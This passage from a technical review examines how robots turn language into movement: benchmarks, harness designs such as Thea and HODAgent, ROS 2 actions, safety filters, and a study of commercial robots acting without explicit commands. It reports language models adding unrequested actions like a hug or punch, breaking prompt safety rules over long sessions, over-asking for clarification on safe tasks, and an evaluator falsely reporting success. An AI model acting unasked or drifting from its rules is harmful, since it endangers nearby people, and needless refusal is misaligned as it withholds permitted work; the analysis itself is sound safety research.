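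*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) uses a separate set of paraphrases, LIBERO-Para, which keeps the task and the scene fixed. Success rates ranged from 51.16% to 82.24% on the paraphrases, but the same models were much closer together on the original wording. The model with the best overall score on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* concludes that any single score for "language robustness" would depend on how the testers had reworded the instructions. Both benchmarks measure tolerance of new wording, so a buyer who wants to know whether a robot follows instructions would still need to name a different target and check whether the robot's behavior changes to match.

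IntentionVLA's office tests come closer to that. The tasks used similar objects, every scene had several distractors, and the team randomised the positions, so an arm that ignored the request would usually have picked up the wrong object. The 45% success rate is low, but it is stronger evidence that the arm used the request than the 97% on LIBERO.

### Stated purposes in driving

Self-driving software usually takes route commands, such as "turn left at the junction". A passenger may instead state a purpose, such as being dropped off somewhere out of the rain, and let the car choose the route and stopping place. Driving also makes it easy to measure how well a car moves separately from whether it did what the passenger wanted, because a car can drive safely and still park in the wrong spot.

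One driving benchmark replaces route commands with purposes stated in ordinary language and pairs them with sensor recordings. A scenario succeeds only if the car's path avoids collisions, is physically drivable and satisfies the stated purpose. A vision-language model judges the last condition. Comparing the path with a human driver's is not enough, because several routes may serve the same purpose.

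A baseline planner, built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, stayed within 1.35 metres of the human path on average and collided in 2.1% of scenarios, but it satisfied all the conditions in only 35.6%. Collisions can explain very few of those failures, so in most of them the planner drove acceptably but did not achieve the intended result. This is a single small model, and larger ones may do better.

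The designers also propose using a generative world model to predict the outcome of a path and compare it with the purpose. This is a sensible way to score a goal that lies beyond the recorded drive, but it adds a second source of error. If the world model wrongly predicts an awning over the pavement, a path that leaves the passenger in the rain will score well. An automated judge can also misinterpret the request in the same way as the planner and approve the result. Asking people to rate a sample of the same paths would show how far the 35.6% can be trusted.

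### Intent tokens

Other driving researchers use "intention" to mean something the car might do. *World4Drive* (2025) draws driving intentions from a set of possible trajectories, with no input from the passenger. It predicts the future scene under each intention in a compact internal representation, then uses the predictions to choose a path. It reports an 18.0% reduction in path error and a 46.7% lower collision rate, without needing people to label what is in the camera images.

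*Constructing the Umwelt* (Sang, 2025) reduces the scene much further. A small network compresses a 224 × 224 overhead grid of the road and moving objects into 16 tokens, each a short vector. The planner uses the tokens from the past two seconds to predict 16 "intent tokens" that represent the next state. A decoder then combines the present and predicted tokens into a path for the next eight seconds. Sang argues that a planner shouldn't reconstruct the whole scene, because a driver attends to the car cutting in and not to every brick along the street.

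He compared versions of the planner by their average distance from the path that the human driver took:

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Without the 16 tokens | 0.881 m |
| With tokens for the present scene | 0.572 m |
| With predicted intent tokens as well | 0.378 m |
| With predicted tokens that must also match the next scene's tokens | 1.029 m |

The last two versions also differ in how they combine possible movements, but that difference alone changed the error by only about a centimetre. The requirement to match the next scene caused the larger error. The intent tokens worked best when training scored only the resulting path and did not directly constrain the tokens' content.

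That helps accuracy but makes the tokens hard to interpret. Sang can display which part of the road each token draws on, and during training the tokens came to specialise in things like lane boundaries, junctions and other vehicles. But the display doesn't show an engineer what each token contributes to the decision.

In closed-loop simulation, where the planner's own driving determines what happens next, the results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Sang trained the planner on 360 scenarios, about an hour and a half of driving. On 12 difficult validation scenarios, it scored 88 when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and 90 when the traffic reacted to the planner. On the full validation set, its scores fell to 30 and 35, while a leading learned planner scored 90 and 83 and a rule-based one scored 93 and 92. Sang presents the full results as proof that the approach is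 feasible, which is reasonable given how little data he used, but they don't support his claim that the planner shows "cognitive intelligence".

He illustrates that claim with a car that misses a planned lane change, nears the edge of the road, steers back into its lane and goes on to "free exploration". The recovery is useful, but the exploration may simply reflect the planner's inputs, which are a map and the recent positions of objects. Because those inputs include no request from a passenger, the intent tokens can represent where the car is about to go but not where a passenger wants to go.

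## The request format between a general model and a robot body

In a 2026 roadmap, Liang and colleagues propose a declared request format instead of learned vectors like IntentionVLA's, which tie one network to another. In their proposal, a general model decides what should change in the surroundings, and a harness, the software between that model and the robot, works out how this particular robot can make the change.

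The general model, called an "embodied brain", is a long-term target and does not exist yet. It would take in camera images, the task, stored memories and a list of what the robot can do. It would output either an intended change, such as "the cup is on the table", or a request for a capability, such as grasping. A harness between the model and the robot's body would identify the objects, convert coordinates, choose controllers, supervise the movement and record the outcome. If the request were to put a peg into a hole, the harness might break this down into moving the arm, gripping a hammer and striking with limited force.

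The harness needs a description of each capability: what inputs it accepts, which coordinates it uses, what must be true before it starts, how long it takes and how it can fail. Liang and colleagues call the model's output an "intent representation", but it represents what the model has committed to doing rather than the person's intent.

### Seven fields

Sharing a file format doesn't make two robots' records comparable if one system predicts pictures and the other outputs motor commands. Liang and colleagues therefore want a standard that specifies seven things, whatever the encoding. The accompanying table shows them for an invented case in which Ana has asked for her tea to be put on the table. The robot is holding the cup, and its base is 0.40 m from the table's near edge.

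| Field | Entry for placing the cup (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Place the held cup on the table |
| Intended change | The cup stands upright on the table, and the gripper is empty |
| Time horizon | 20 seconds |
| Reference frame | Distances start at the table's near edge and heights at the floor; the target is 0.30 m in and 0.72 m up |
| Uncertainty | The table's height may be wrong by 0.02 m |
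| Assumptions about the body | The arm reaches 0.80 m, and the gripper can keep a cup level |
| Observed outcome | Blank until the harness fills it in |

Without the reference frame, the harness might measure the 0.30 m from the robot's base. The robot would then open its gripper 10 cm short of the table and drop the tea on the floor.

If the request omits the uncertainty, the harness treats the height of 0.72 m as exact. If the table is really 0.70 m high, the cup falls the last 2 cm and the tea splashes. If it is 0.74 m high, the arm pushes the cup into the tabletop. If the request listed an uncertainty of 0.02 m, the harness could choose a controller that lowers the cup slowly until it senses contact.

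The assumptions about the body matter when Ana replaces her robot with one whose arm reaches only 0.60 m. The target is 0.70 m from the base, so the new arm would be 10 cm short even when fully extended. If the request states the assumed reach, the harness can detect the mismatch before anything moves and drive the robot closer before it reaches for the target.

The seven fields describe a shared record, which is why they include an outcome. For the request itself, Liang and colleagues also allow constraints and conditions for completion or recovery. "Put it on Ana's left" could be a constraint. Suppose Ana's right arm is in a cast and a laptop is in the chosen spot. A harness that has only the constraint may find no free space and give up, or relax the constraint and put the tea on her right. If the request also included the reason, the harness could look for any place her left hand can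 reach. The proposed format has no dedicated field for the reason or for the person who made the request.

### Thea and the tool-calling loop

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Thea, a working harness adapted from the software that runs coding agents. In a coding agent, a language model calls a tool (such as a program that runs tests), reads the result and chooses the next call. Thea's tools are robot capabilities such as `navigate_to` and `pick_up`.

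A coding agent can read the files it works on, and most commands report whether they succeeded. A robot has neither advantage. Thea therefore keeps a scene graph, a list of objects with their positions, relations and the time the robot last saw them. It also has an evaluator, a vision-language model that judges each manipulation. A call to pick up a bottle works like this:

1. The harness checks the call and can change or block it.
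2. A policy or a generated program moves the arm.
3. The harness starts the evaluator automatically, so the planning model cannot skip it.
4. The evaluator compares the current camera images with a short description of what a successful pick-up looks like. It returns "success", "failure" or "in progress", with its evidence and, for a failure, a reason such as "the robot stopped too far from the bottle".
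5. A success updates the scene graph. After a failure, the planning model chooses what to do, such as moving the base closer.

The evaluator doesn't receive the planning model's reasoning or its claim to have succeeded, which keeps the model from grading its own work. It also doesn't receive the person's request, and the tool's description of success is the same for every call, so the evaluator would approve tea placed on the wrong side of Ana.

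People's preferences are stored elsewhere, in memory and in text files called skills. One skill contains rules for tidying a desk. In a demonstration, the robot waited until the desk was unoccupied, threw away an empty juice bottle and left a laptop and a charging power bank alone. It messaged the user first but didn't wait for a reply. Wang and colleagues treat skills as advice that the model doesn't have to follow, so a rule like "never throw away a passport" would be safer as a check on the tool that drops things into the bin.

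Thea can also ask the user questions. When a user wanted a bottle of water and the robot found none, it asked which of the available drinks to bring instead, and then delivered orange juice.

### Thea's trials

Wang and colleagues compared Thea with other systems on three tasks using a wheeled humanoid, the Astribot S1. Each system had 20 trials at putting one object in a basket, 20 at moving every object from a table into the basket, and 15 at fetching an object from one table and delivering it to another. Thea had the highest success rate on all three tasks. Its lead was small on the single-object task and grew as the tasks got longer.

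Two of the systems compared with Thea, a version of SayCan and a system that writes and revises robot programs, used the same tools as Thea, so the comparison is a fair test of how each system organises its tools. But the team didn't remove Thea's parts one at a time, so the trials don't show how much the evaluator, the scene graph and the model's freedom to change its plan each contributed.

The evaluator classified 90 moments from three robots, divided equally among finished, failed and continuing actions, and was right in 93.3% of them. All six errors were false reports of success, two for failed actions and four for actions still in progress. This is the more harmful kind of error because it makes the harness skip a retry or stop an action too soon.

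Wang and colleagues also calculate how much retrying should help. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, the evaluator is right with probability α, and the robot may make k attempts. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, which happens with probability

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The probability that a step ends in a correctly recognised success is then

pα(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

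With p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and k = 5, this comes to 0.98 per step and 0.91 for five steps in a row. Without checks, the figure for five steps is 0.8^5, or 0.33.

These are predictions from a formula that assumes the robot can retry under the same conditions after a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption cautious because a good harness adjusts each new attempt. But it is optimistic for fragile objects. If one failure in four broke the object, even a robot with a perfect evaluator and unlimited retries would complete only about 74% of five-step tasks.

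### HODAgent and its adapter

Thea's model waits for each tool to finish before it chooses the next one. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep listening while the robot moves. One module interprets speech and images, another plans, a third carries out actions, and a shared memory records which parts of the job are complete.

The same planning software runs in Isaac Sim, a simulator, and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. It chooses an action such as "move forward" or "wave", and an adapter translates the action into calls to the simulator or to the G1's whole-body controller. Images, robot state and execution results come back in a common format. The adapters can offer different actions. For example, only the simulator can teleport a robot back to its starting point, so the G1's adapter omits that command. The G1's adapter also rejects unsupported requests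 and limits distance, speed and duration.

In simulation, a language model played visitors who asked the robot to guide them to two or three places. Chen and colleagues compared HODAgent with ReAct, a simpler loop that chooses each action from the current request, the latest observation and the previous result. A case counted as a success only if the robot completed the route and gave acceptable service. Over 164 cases, HODAgent raised the success rate from 75.0% to 84.8% with one model and from 72.6% to 91.5% with another.

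Only 15 of those cases included an interruption during movement, so the totals are weak evidence that the system handles such interruptions well, the ability that most distinguishes its design. The same language model also played the visitors and judged the service, so it may have favoured the kind of conversation it produces.

The trials on the physical robot were harder:

| Level | Examples | Passed |
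|---|---|---|
| Single abilities | Speaking, walking forward, turning, waving, halting | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Combined abilities | Speaking while moving, walking and then waving | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Complete tasks | Finding a person by clothing colour and giving a high five | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

The robot handled a spoken correction during movement in six of ten trials. None of these tests included another system for comparison, and the tasks differed from those in simulation. The tests show that one planner can work through both adapters, but they don't establish that success in the simulator predicts success on the G1. Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

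In one episode, a user asked the G1 to find a person in black and wave. As the robot approached, that person said, "Stop approaching me!" The robot began another 0.3 m step 1.46 seconds later, while the speech model was still processing the request. The robot then stopped and dropped the task. The system interpreted the request correctly, but too late to prevent that step.

Thea and HODAgent put the information in the seven fields in different places:

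| Field | Thea | HODAgent on the G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Tool name and settings | Named action and settings |
| Intended change | Fixed description for each tool | Goal held by the planner and memory |
| Time horizon | Step budget for some policies | Time limit on each movement |
| Reference frame | Object names, or directions from the robot | Directions from the robot |
| Uncertainty | Confidence for each object in the scene graph | None in a movement request |
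| Body | Written profile of reach, sensors and mobility | List of actions the adapter offers |
| Outcome | Evaluator's verdict | Camera images and robot state |

An engineer therefore couldn't put HODAgent's planner on top of Thea's tools without writing another translation. But both designs separate accepting a command from completing it, and any shared format would need to preserve that distinction.

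### ROS 2 actions

Robotics already has a widely used interface for tasks that take time. ROS 2, the current version of the open-source Robot Operating System, calls it an action. One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server. For a robot driving to a table, the messages might be:

| Message | Sent by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Client | A position and heading, with the name of the reference frame |
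| Reply to the goal | Server | Accepted or rejected |
| Feedback | Server, repeatedly | 1.2 m left to travel |
| Cancellation | Client | Stop pursuing this goal |
| Result | Server, at the end | Succeeded, aborted or cancelled, plus data such as an error code |

ROS 2 defines how goals, feedback and results are exchanged, and the developer of each action defines what they contain. The server determines how to respond to a cancellation request and may refuse it. Refusing can be sensible, since an arm halfway through setting down hot tea shouldn't let go.

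The ability to cancel a goal would not by itself have prevented the G1's extra step, because the delay came from interpreting the words, and the planner can cancel a goal only after it has interpreted them as a request to stop. A designer could add a small detector for words like "stop" that cancels the current goal at once. The larger model could then interpret what the person meant.

The standard exchange has no field for who made the request, why they made it, what else they would insist on, the planner's confidence in its interpretation, or which substitutes would be acceptable. A developer could add a line of text giving the reason, but it would affect the movement only if the server's code used it. The server also sets the "succeeded" status itself, so if the goal was a position on Ana's right, it will report success once it has put the tea there.

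### A limit close to the motors

One way to build a safety filter is with a control barrier function, a formula for how much room remains before the robot breaks a limit. To keep a robot at least half a metre from a person, the designer can use

h = distance − 0.5 m

The robot respects the limit as long as h is zero or more. The filter also restricts how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a number the designer chooses. If γ is 1 per second and the person stands still, the robot's approach speed in metres per second must not exceed h in metres.

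| Distance | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

The filter changes a command only as much as the rule requires. It leaves a command to approach at 0.6 m/s unchanged when the robot is 1.5 m away, but reduces it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. A robot that always moves at the highest permitted speed keeps slowing down, so in theory it never reaches the half-metre line.

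The proof depends on accurate distance readings and on motors that follow commands closely enough. People also move, so if someone 0.7 m away walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or more to satisfy the rule. If there is a wall behind the robot, it can't back away, and the limit may not hold.

The formula has no term for a request, so the filter treats a robot bringing Ana her tea the same as one walking past her to the sink or approaching after she has told it to stop. If the person in black had been 0.7 m from the G1, the filter would have cut the extra step from 0.3 m to less than 0.2 m, but it would still have let the robot move closer. To forbid the whole step, some part of the software has to represent that the person said no.

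This independence is useful when a translation layer sends a movement that nobody asked for, because the limit still applies. But the limit can also block a movement that a person wants. If the designer measures the distance from the gripper, the robot can't hand Ana her cup and will move slowly towards the half-metre line without reaching her. Zheng's value layer, which evaluates the purpose of an action, could in principle distinguish a welcome handover from an unwanted approach.

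### Returning a refusal to the planner

If the filter slows the robot without reporting it, the planner may conclude that the arm is faulty, or keep sending the same command. For the handover, a useful report could contain:

- **Request:** hand the cup to Ana.
- **Limit:** the gripper must stay at least 0.5 m from people.
- **Measurement:** the gripper is 0.51 m away.
- **Change made:** the filter reduced the approach speed from 0.2 m/s to 0.01 m/s.
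- **Still possible:** put the cup on the table, or move back.

The filter can supply only the limit, the measurement and the change. The harness has to match them to the request and work out the alternatives. The planner could then put the tea on the table and tell Ana where it is. The planner should be able to change its plan but not the limit, because otherwise it could misread a request and remove the limit that protects against that mistake.

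Thea has a simpler version for base movements. Before each movement, the harness rechecks the space around the robot. It shortens a step that is too long and blocks navigation if no direction is clear. The harness reports a blocked call to the model as an ordinary failure, and too many failures stop the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limits on force and safety around people are still unsolved in their system.

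The standard ROS 2 reply to a rejected goal contains no reason, so a developer who wants the robot to report one has to plan for it. One solution is for the server to accept the goal, check it against the relevant limit, and abort with an explanation in the result if the goal exceeds it.

### A shared format or end-to-end training

The main argument for a shared format is that it lets different robot bodies reuse the same general model. A motor command makes sense only for a particular body, reference frame and controller. Liang and colleagues note that Open X-Embodiment collects data from 22 kinds of robot, but its datasets still use different control conventions. If the model stated its requests explicitly in a shared format, a laboratory could replace a gripper and its adapter but keep the model. If a robot spilled something, engineers could also check whether the request, the coordinates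 or the grasp was wrong.

The argument for end-to-end training is that nobody can list every useful detail in advance. A network trained from camera images to movements can learn how to tilt a full cup without anyone defining a field for it. It can also react faster than a harness that calls a language model before every action, and Wang and colleagues concede that Thea doesn't yet act in real time. Prescribing what an intermediate code must mean can worsen performance, as it did in Sang's driving planner.

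Some evidence suggests that language models do better when they direct existing skills than when they control motors directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several models control robot bodies through interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves but did well when they supervised trained policies. Hi Robot's advantage over a single model is consistent with this.

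An agent built for software engineering can control a robot without demonstrations, at least in simulation. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), such an agent succeeded in 84.9%, 85.7% and 96% of trials on three benchmarks, close to the success rates of VLAs trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task. But the agent had access to the simulator's state, which a physical robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

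These results support dividing the work between a planner and skills, but they don't show that the seven fields are the right ones or that different laboratories should share them. Learned models can also transfer between bodies without such a format. π0.7 did so when folding shirts, although it isn't purely end-to-end because it uses written subtasks and goal pictures.

The two approaches can be combined. Liang and colleagues allow engineers to train all the parts together, as long as people can still inspect the intended change, its translation, the chosen capability, the action and the outcome. They describe the benefits of their format as hypotheses. To test them directly, they propose keeping the request the same, changing the tool or the body, and reporting the resources the new adapter required and any remaining loss in performance. To compare this with end-to-end training, experimenters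 could give a single network the same amount of data from the new body.

Neither Thea nor HODAgent has had that test. Thea ran on three robots, but Wang and colleagues compared it with other systems on only one of them.

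## Unrequested actions on four commercial robots

Thea and HODAgent are research systems, but robots already on sale also turn a language model's output into movement. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of these robots would move without an explicit command. They used three humanoids (the AgiBot X2, Unitree G1 and Booster K1) and a robot dog (the Unitree Go2). Moving was usually a mistake in this test, whereas the VLA benchmarks checked whether a robot follows the instruction it gets.

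The four robots share a design. A language model, often running in the cloud, receives what the person said along with a prompt that lists the robot's skills and safety rules. It returns a spoken reply and an action command, such as "walk one metre" or "none". The manufacturer's translation layer matches the command to an entry in a fixed table of skills, and small models and controllers carry out the skill. The K1's table has 19 entries under most of its settings, and the X2's has 56.

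The language model sends the robot's body only the name of a skill and perhaps a number. The command does not record who asked for the movement, or whether anyone did.

### Three readings of one remark

Huang and colleagues compare what a person meant, how the language model interpreted the person, and how the execution layer interpreted the model's output. If all three match, the robot does what the person asked. They distinguish three ways the three can differ.

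| Failure | What the person wanted | Language model's reading | Execution layer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Example code to read | Example code to read | Perform a movement named in the code |
| Misread remark | A better explanation | Walk | Walk |
| Added goal | A description of an embrace | A description, and a hug | A hug |

In a mistranslation, the language model interprets the person's request correctly, but the translation layer misinterprets the model's answer. One mistranslation made a G1 throw a punch. Mistranslation could also happen when someone learning to program asks the robot for a few lines of code. The model writes them as text to read, but the translation layer finds the name of a skill in the text and runs that skill. The researchers reverse-engineered Unitree's translation software and found that it can rely on matching patterns of characters, which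 may not distinguish a command from a mention of one.

The misread remark in the table also comes from a G1. A user said that an explanation was no use. The model's reply was a question about whether the user meant moving a metre to the left, and the software issued a walking command without waiting for an answer. The distance in that command was minus one, apparently a step backwards, which matches neither the remark nor the reply. Huang and colleagues class this as a case where the outputs of the model and the execution layer roughly match, but a second error seems to have occurred between them.

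A user asked an X2 to imagine a soft embrace. The model described the feeling and added that it could also perform a hug, and the robot performed one.

A misread remark is hard to distinguish from an added goal. The study gives a person mentioning a location as an example of a misread remark and a person mentioning a street as an example of an added goal, but in both cases the model decides that the robot should go somewhere. The study does not report how often two people would sort a case the same way.

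### What the tests counted

The team ran 133,400 tests in 44 settings, according to the abstract (the introduction gives more than 134,000). The settings varied the robot and its persona, the character the K1 plays in conversation. Language models wrote the test inputs but did not control the robots. The researchers recorded each robot with a camera and a microphone and used its internal logs where they could.

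The logs mattered because, in a separate check on the G1, motion capture could observe only 831 of the 1,783 commands that reached the robot. Most of the others failed because the robot was in the wrong state, for example sitting down when the command was to walk, so a stray command does not always make the robot move.

The researchers replayed each promising input six times in fresh sessions, twice with no added context, twice with harmless context and twice with interfering context. They counted an action as verified if at least one input produced it again in at least one replay. By this measure, they could trigger up to 94.1% of the G1's actions without an explicit command.

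Requiring only one success in six attempts is a lenient test. An input that works one time in six has a 1 − (5/6)^6 chance of passing, or about two in three, and each action could have several inputs. The denominator of the 94.1% figure is also unclear. The study lists 23 actions for the G1 in one place and 42 in another, and neither total can produce 94.1%. Sixteen out of 17 would, so the count may leave out some actions.

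The share of candidate inputs that passed the replays varied a great deal between robots, as the next table shows. Each range in the table covers the different language models that wrote the inputs.

| Robot | Inputs that passed |
|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 | 78–100% |
| Unitree G1 | 28–90% |
| Unitree Go2 | 4–50% |

The researchers also retested ten inputs that had worked on the G1, both unchanged and at four levels of alteration, with about 60 runs at each level. The unchanged inputs produced the same action in 71.7% of runs, a different action in 13.3% and no action in 15.0%. When the researchers reworded the inputs without changing the meaning, the robot took the same action in half the runs. These failures can therefore recur, though an owner who saw one might not be able to reproduce it.

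These figures don't measure how often a robot moves unasked in ordinary use. The researchers were searching for failures, and an action counts toward coverage once they find one input that triggers it, however unlikely anyone is to say it. A robot could therefore reach 100% coverage and still never make an unrequested movement in ordinary use. Coverage also gives a wave the same weight as a leap. Estimating the everyday rate would require recording normal conversations with these robots and counting the unrequested movements per hour.

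### Where the failures began

Huang and colleagues classified 1,388 failures. Almost half came from their own set-up, which connected Google's planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 to the G1 and Go2 using prompts and action mappings they had reconstructed. The counts for the robots' own software exclude the Go2, which by default responds to nearly every input with some behaviour.

| Failure | Robots' own software | Researchers' set-up | Total |
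|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| Misread remark | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Added goal | 664 | 576 | 1,240 |

Added goals make up 89% of all failures and 91% of the failures with the robots' own software, so the researchers' set-up does not explain why added goals are the most common failure. But these percentages cover only the failures that one search found, and a different search might have found more mistranslations.

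The classification also seems incomplete. It contains only one failure for the X2, yet 91.3% of the X2 candidates from one of the models that wrote inputs passed the replays, which requires at least 23 candidates. The study does not explain the difference.

### Compression as an explanation

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to a "semantic compression mismatch", in which a language model can represent an endless range of meanings but the execution layer has only a few dozen skills. Developers build the two parts separately and for different purposes, so nothing ensures that a sentence keeps its meaning when it is converted into a skill. The researchers add that language models sometimes invent goals.

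The explanation fits the mistranslations best. A program that searches text for skill names cannot represent "this is only an example". Mistranslations on the G1 also rose from 3 with its own software to 32 with the researchers' planner, as one would expect when parts from different sources are combined. However, the comparison is loose because the list of available actions also grew.

It fits the other 94% of failures less well, because in those the language model itself called for the action before the translation layer had compressed anything. Although the model has to choose from the same short list, that list includes "none", which was the right choice.

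The K1's results also count against a simple version of the theory. With the same 19 actions, its classified failures ranged from zero under the Gentle Ella persona to 140 under Alien Weirdo. The number of skills cannot explain that difference, but the instructions to act in character might. The manufacturer may also have intended some of the added goals. The persona with the most failures, 349, was Cute Pet, and people expect a pet to move without being told to. A cleaner test would keep the robot, model and persona fixed and change only the length of the skill list.

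*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares three authors with the robot study, argues that many failures come from mismatches between the parts of a system rather than from a flaw in one part. The robot study's counts only partly support this view, since most of the failures began in the language model. A case on the Go2 supports it better. The Go2 is supposed to ask for confirmation before a forward jump, which could hit someone nearby. The language model, which was responsible for this check, detected no dangerous request and did not ask, but the translation layer produced the jump anyway.

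### Hints that people do want a robot to take

The study neither proposes nor tests a remedy. The simplest would be to stop the robot from moving without an explicit command, but people often don't give one. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Indirect Speech Acts in Task-Based Interactions*, report experimental evidence that people tend to phrase directives to robots indirectly, especially where social convention calls for it.

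IEEE Spectrum reports that researchers secretly controlled a robot waiter and had it take indirect requests literally. When a customer asked, "Can I have one water?", it replied, "Yes, that is permissible," and asked for the order again.

HARMONIC's robot began diagnosing an engine because Daniel mentioned that it was overheating. This is close to an added goal under Huang and colleagues' definitions. It counts as help only because Daniel wanted the engine fixed, which can't be determined from the form of his sentence. In open dialogue, however, Threlkeld and de Ruiter (2022) found that sentence structure is often a good guide to whether someone is making a request, and that requests phrased as questions were rare.

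### Marking which text is executable

A translation layer that reads commands only from a dedicated field, and not from the spoken reply, would avoid running example code. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the language model must produce a structured command that passes a grammar check before it reaches the execution layer. If the command fails, the model receives an error message. A grammar check alone would still accept a well-formed command for an unwanted action, such as a hug.

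*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for excavators that also checks where a command came from. The skill and the destination must carry a cryptographic mark from a trusted source, while sensor readings may fill in only certain numbers. In a simulated test suite, the full system blocked all 552 attacks and accepted all 120 legitimate commands. Without the source check, 48 attacks succeeded.

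This could also stop added goals, because a skill that the language model added would have no trusted source. But it works for an excavator because an operator first issues a formal work order. A person chatting with a robot at home names no skills, so some component has to interpret the conversation before any skill can be marked with its source.

### Confirming risky movements

The Go2's jump suggests that the request for confirmation should come after translation, once the software has selected the skill to run. A rule in the language model's prompt is less dependable. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested four models in text-based sessions of 100 turns, giving them rules such as halting when a person is within half a metre. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in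 a session. Shortening the conversation history reduced overall errors for all three of these models but nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's rule violations, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session.

Asking has a cost as well. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets the threshold for asking by assigning a number to each mistake. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about an unsafe one costs 2, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, executing it is cheaper than asking when

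20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

This gives p > 18/19, so the robot should be about 95% sure before executing the instruction. If the alternative is only that the instruction is ambiguous, the penalty is 5 for executing it wrongly and 0 for asking, so the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%. In text-only tests with three small language models, the method executed none of 142 unsafe instructions, though each decision required eleven model outputs.

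General models tend to ask for clarification too often when they decide for themselves whether to approve a task. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with SafeGate, which uses a language model to list hazards and then applies fixed rules. On 230 tasks, SafeGate approved 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also approved no unsafe tasks, but they asked for clarification on 48.2% and 79.5% of the safe ones, respectively. SafeGate asked too rarely about ambiguous tasks, seeking clarification on only 28.3% of them.

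Both methods sort instructions, but the remarks that triggered these robots' actions mostly weren't instructions. CATWAY's four categories are clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe, and none of them covers a remark that isn't a request. If the software passed CATWAY the command "hug" instead of the conversation, that command might seem both clear and safe. A companion robot may only need to ask a short question before it acts. The X2 had already told its user that it could perform a hug, and it only needed to wait for an answer.

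### Comparing the action with the request

A separate component could receive the person's own words and the skill about to run, and check whether the request calls for that skill. This would cover all three failures because the check would not rely on the language model's interpretation or the translation. Thea's evaluator could not do this because it never receives the person's request.

*SafeMind* (2025) comes closer, describing a module that receives the task, the plan, the low-level actions and a list of safety constraints. If the actions break a constraint, the module identifies whether the planner or the executor made the mistake and has to plan again. This would help engineers tell whether the robot misread the request or mistranslated the plan into actions. But the module only checks for broken constraints, so it could miss an unwanted hug that breaks none.

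The excavator system makes a more exact comparison by tying the operator's approval to one particular motion, checking that this is the motion about to run, and continuing to check while the machine moves. When the operator closed a dumping site during a simulated dump, up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil still landed there, compared with up to 1.23 when the system checked only at the start.

A conversation has no approved motion to compare the robot's action with, so the judge would probably have to be another language model, which might interpret a remark about an embrace as the first did. Huang and colleagues have most of the material needed to test such a judge. Researchers could give it the team's 1,388 failures mixed with genuine indirect requests, such as the order for water, and count how many unwanted actions it allows and how many wanted ones it blocks.
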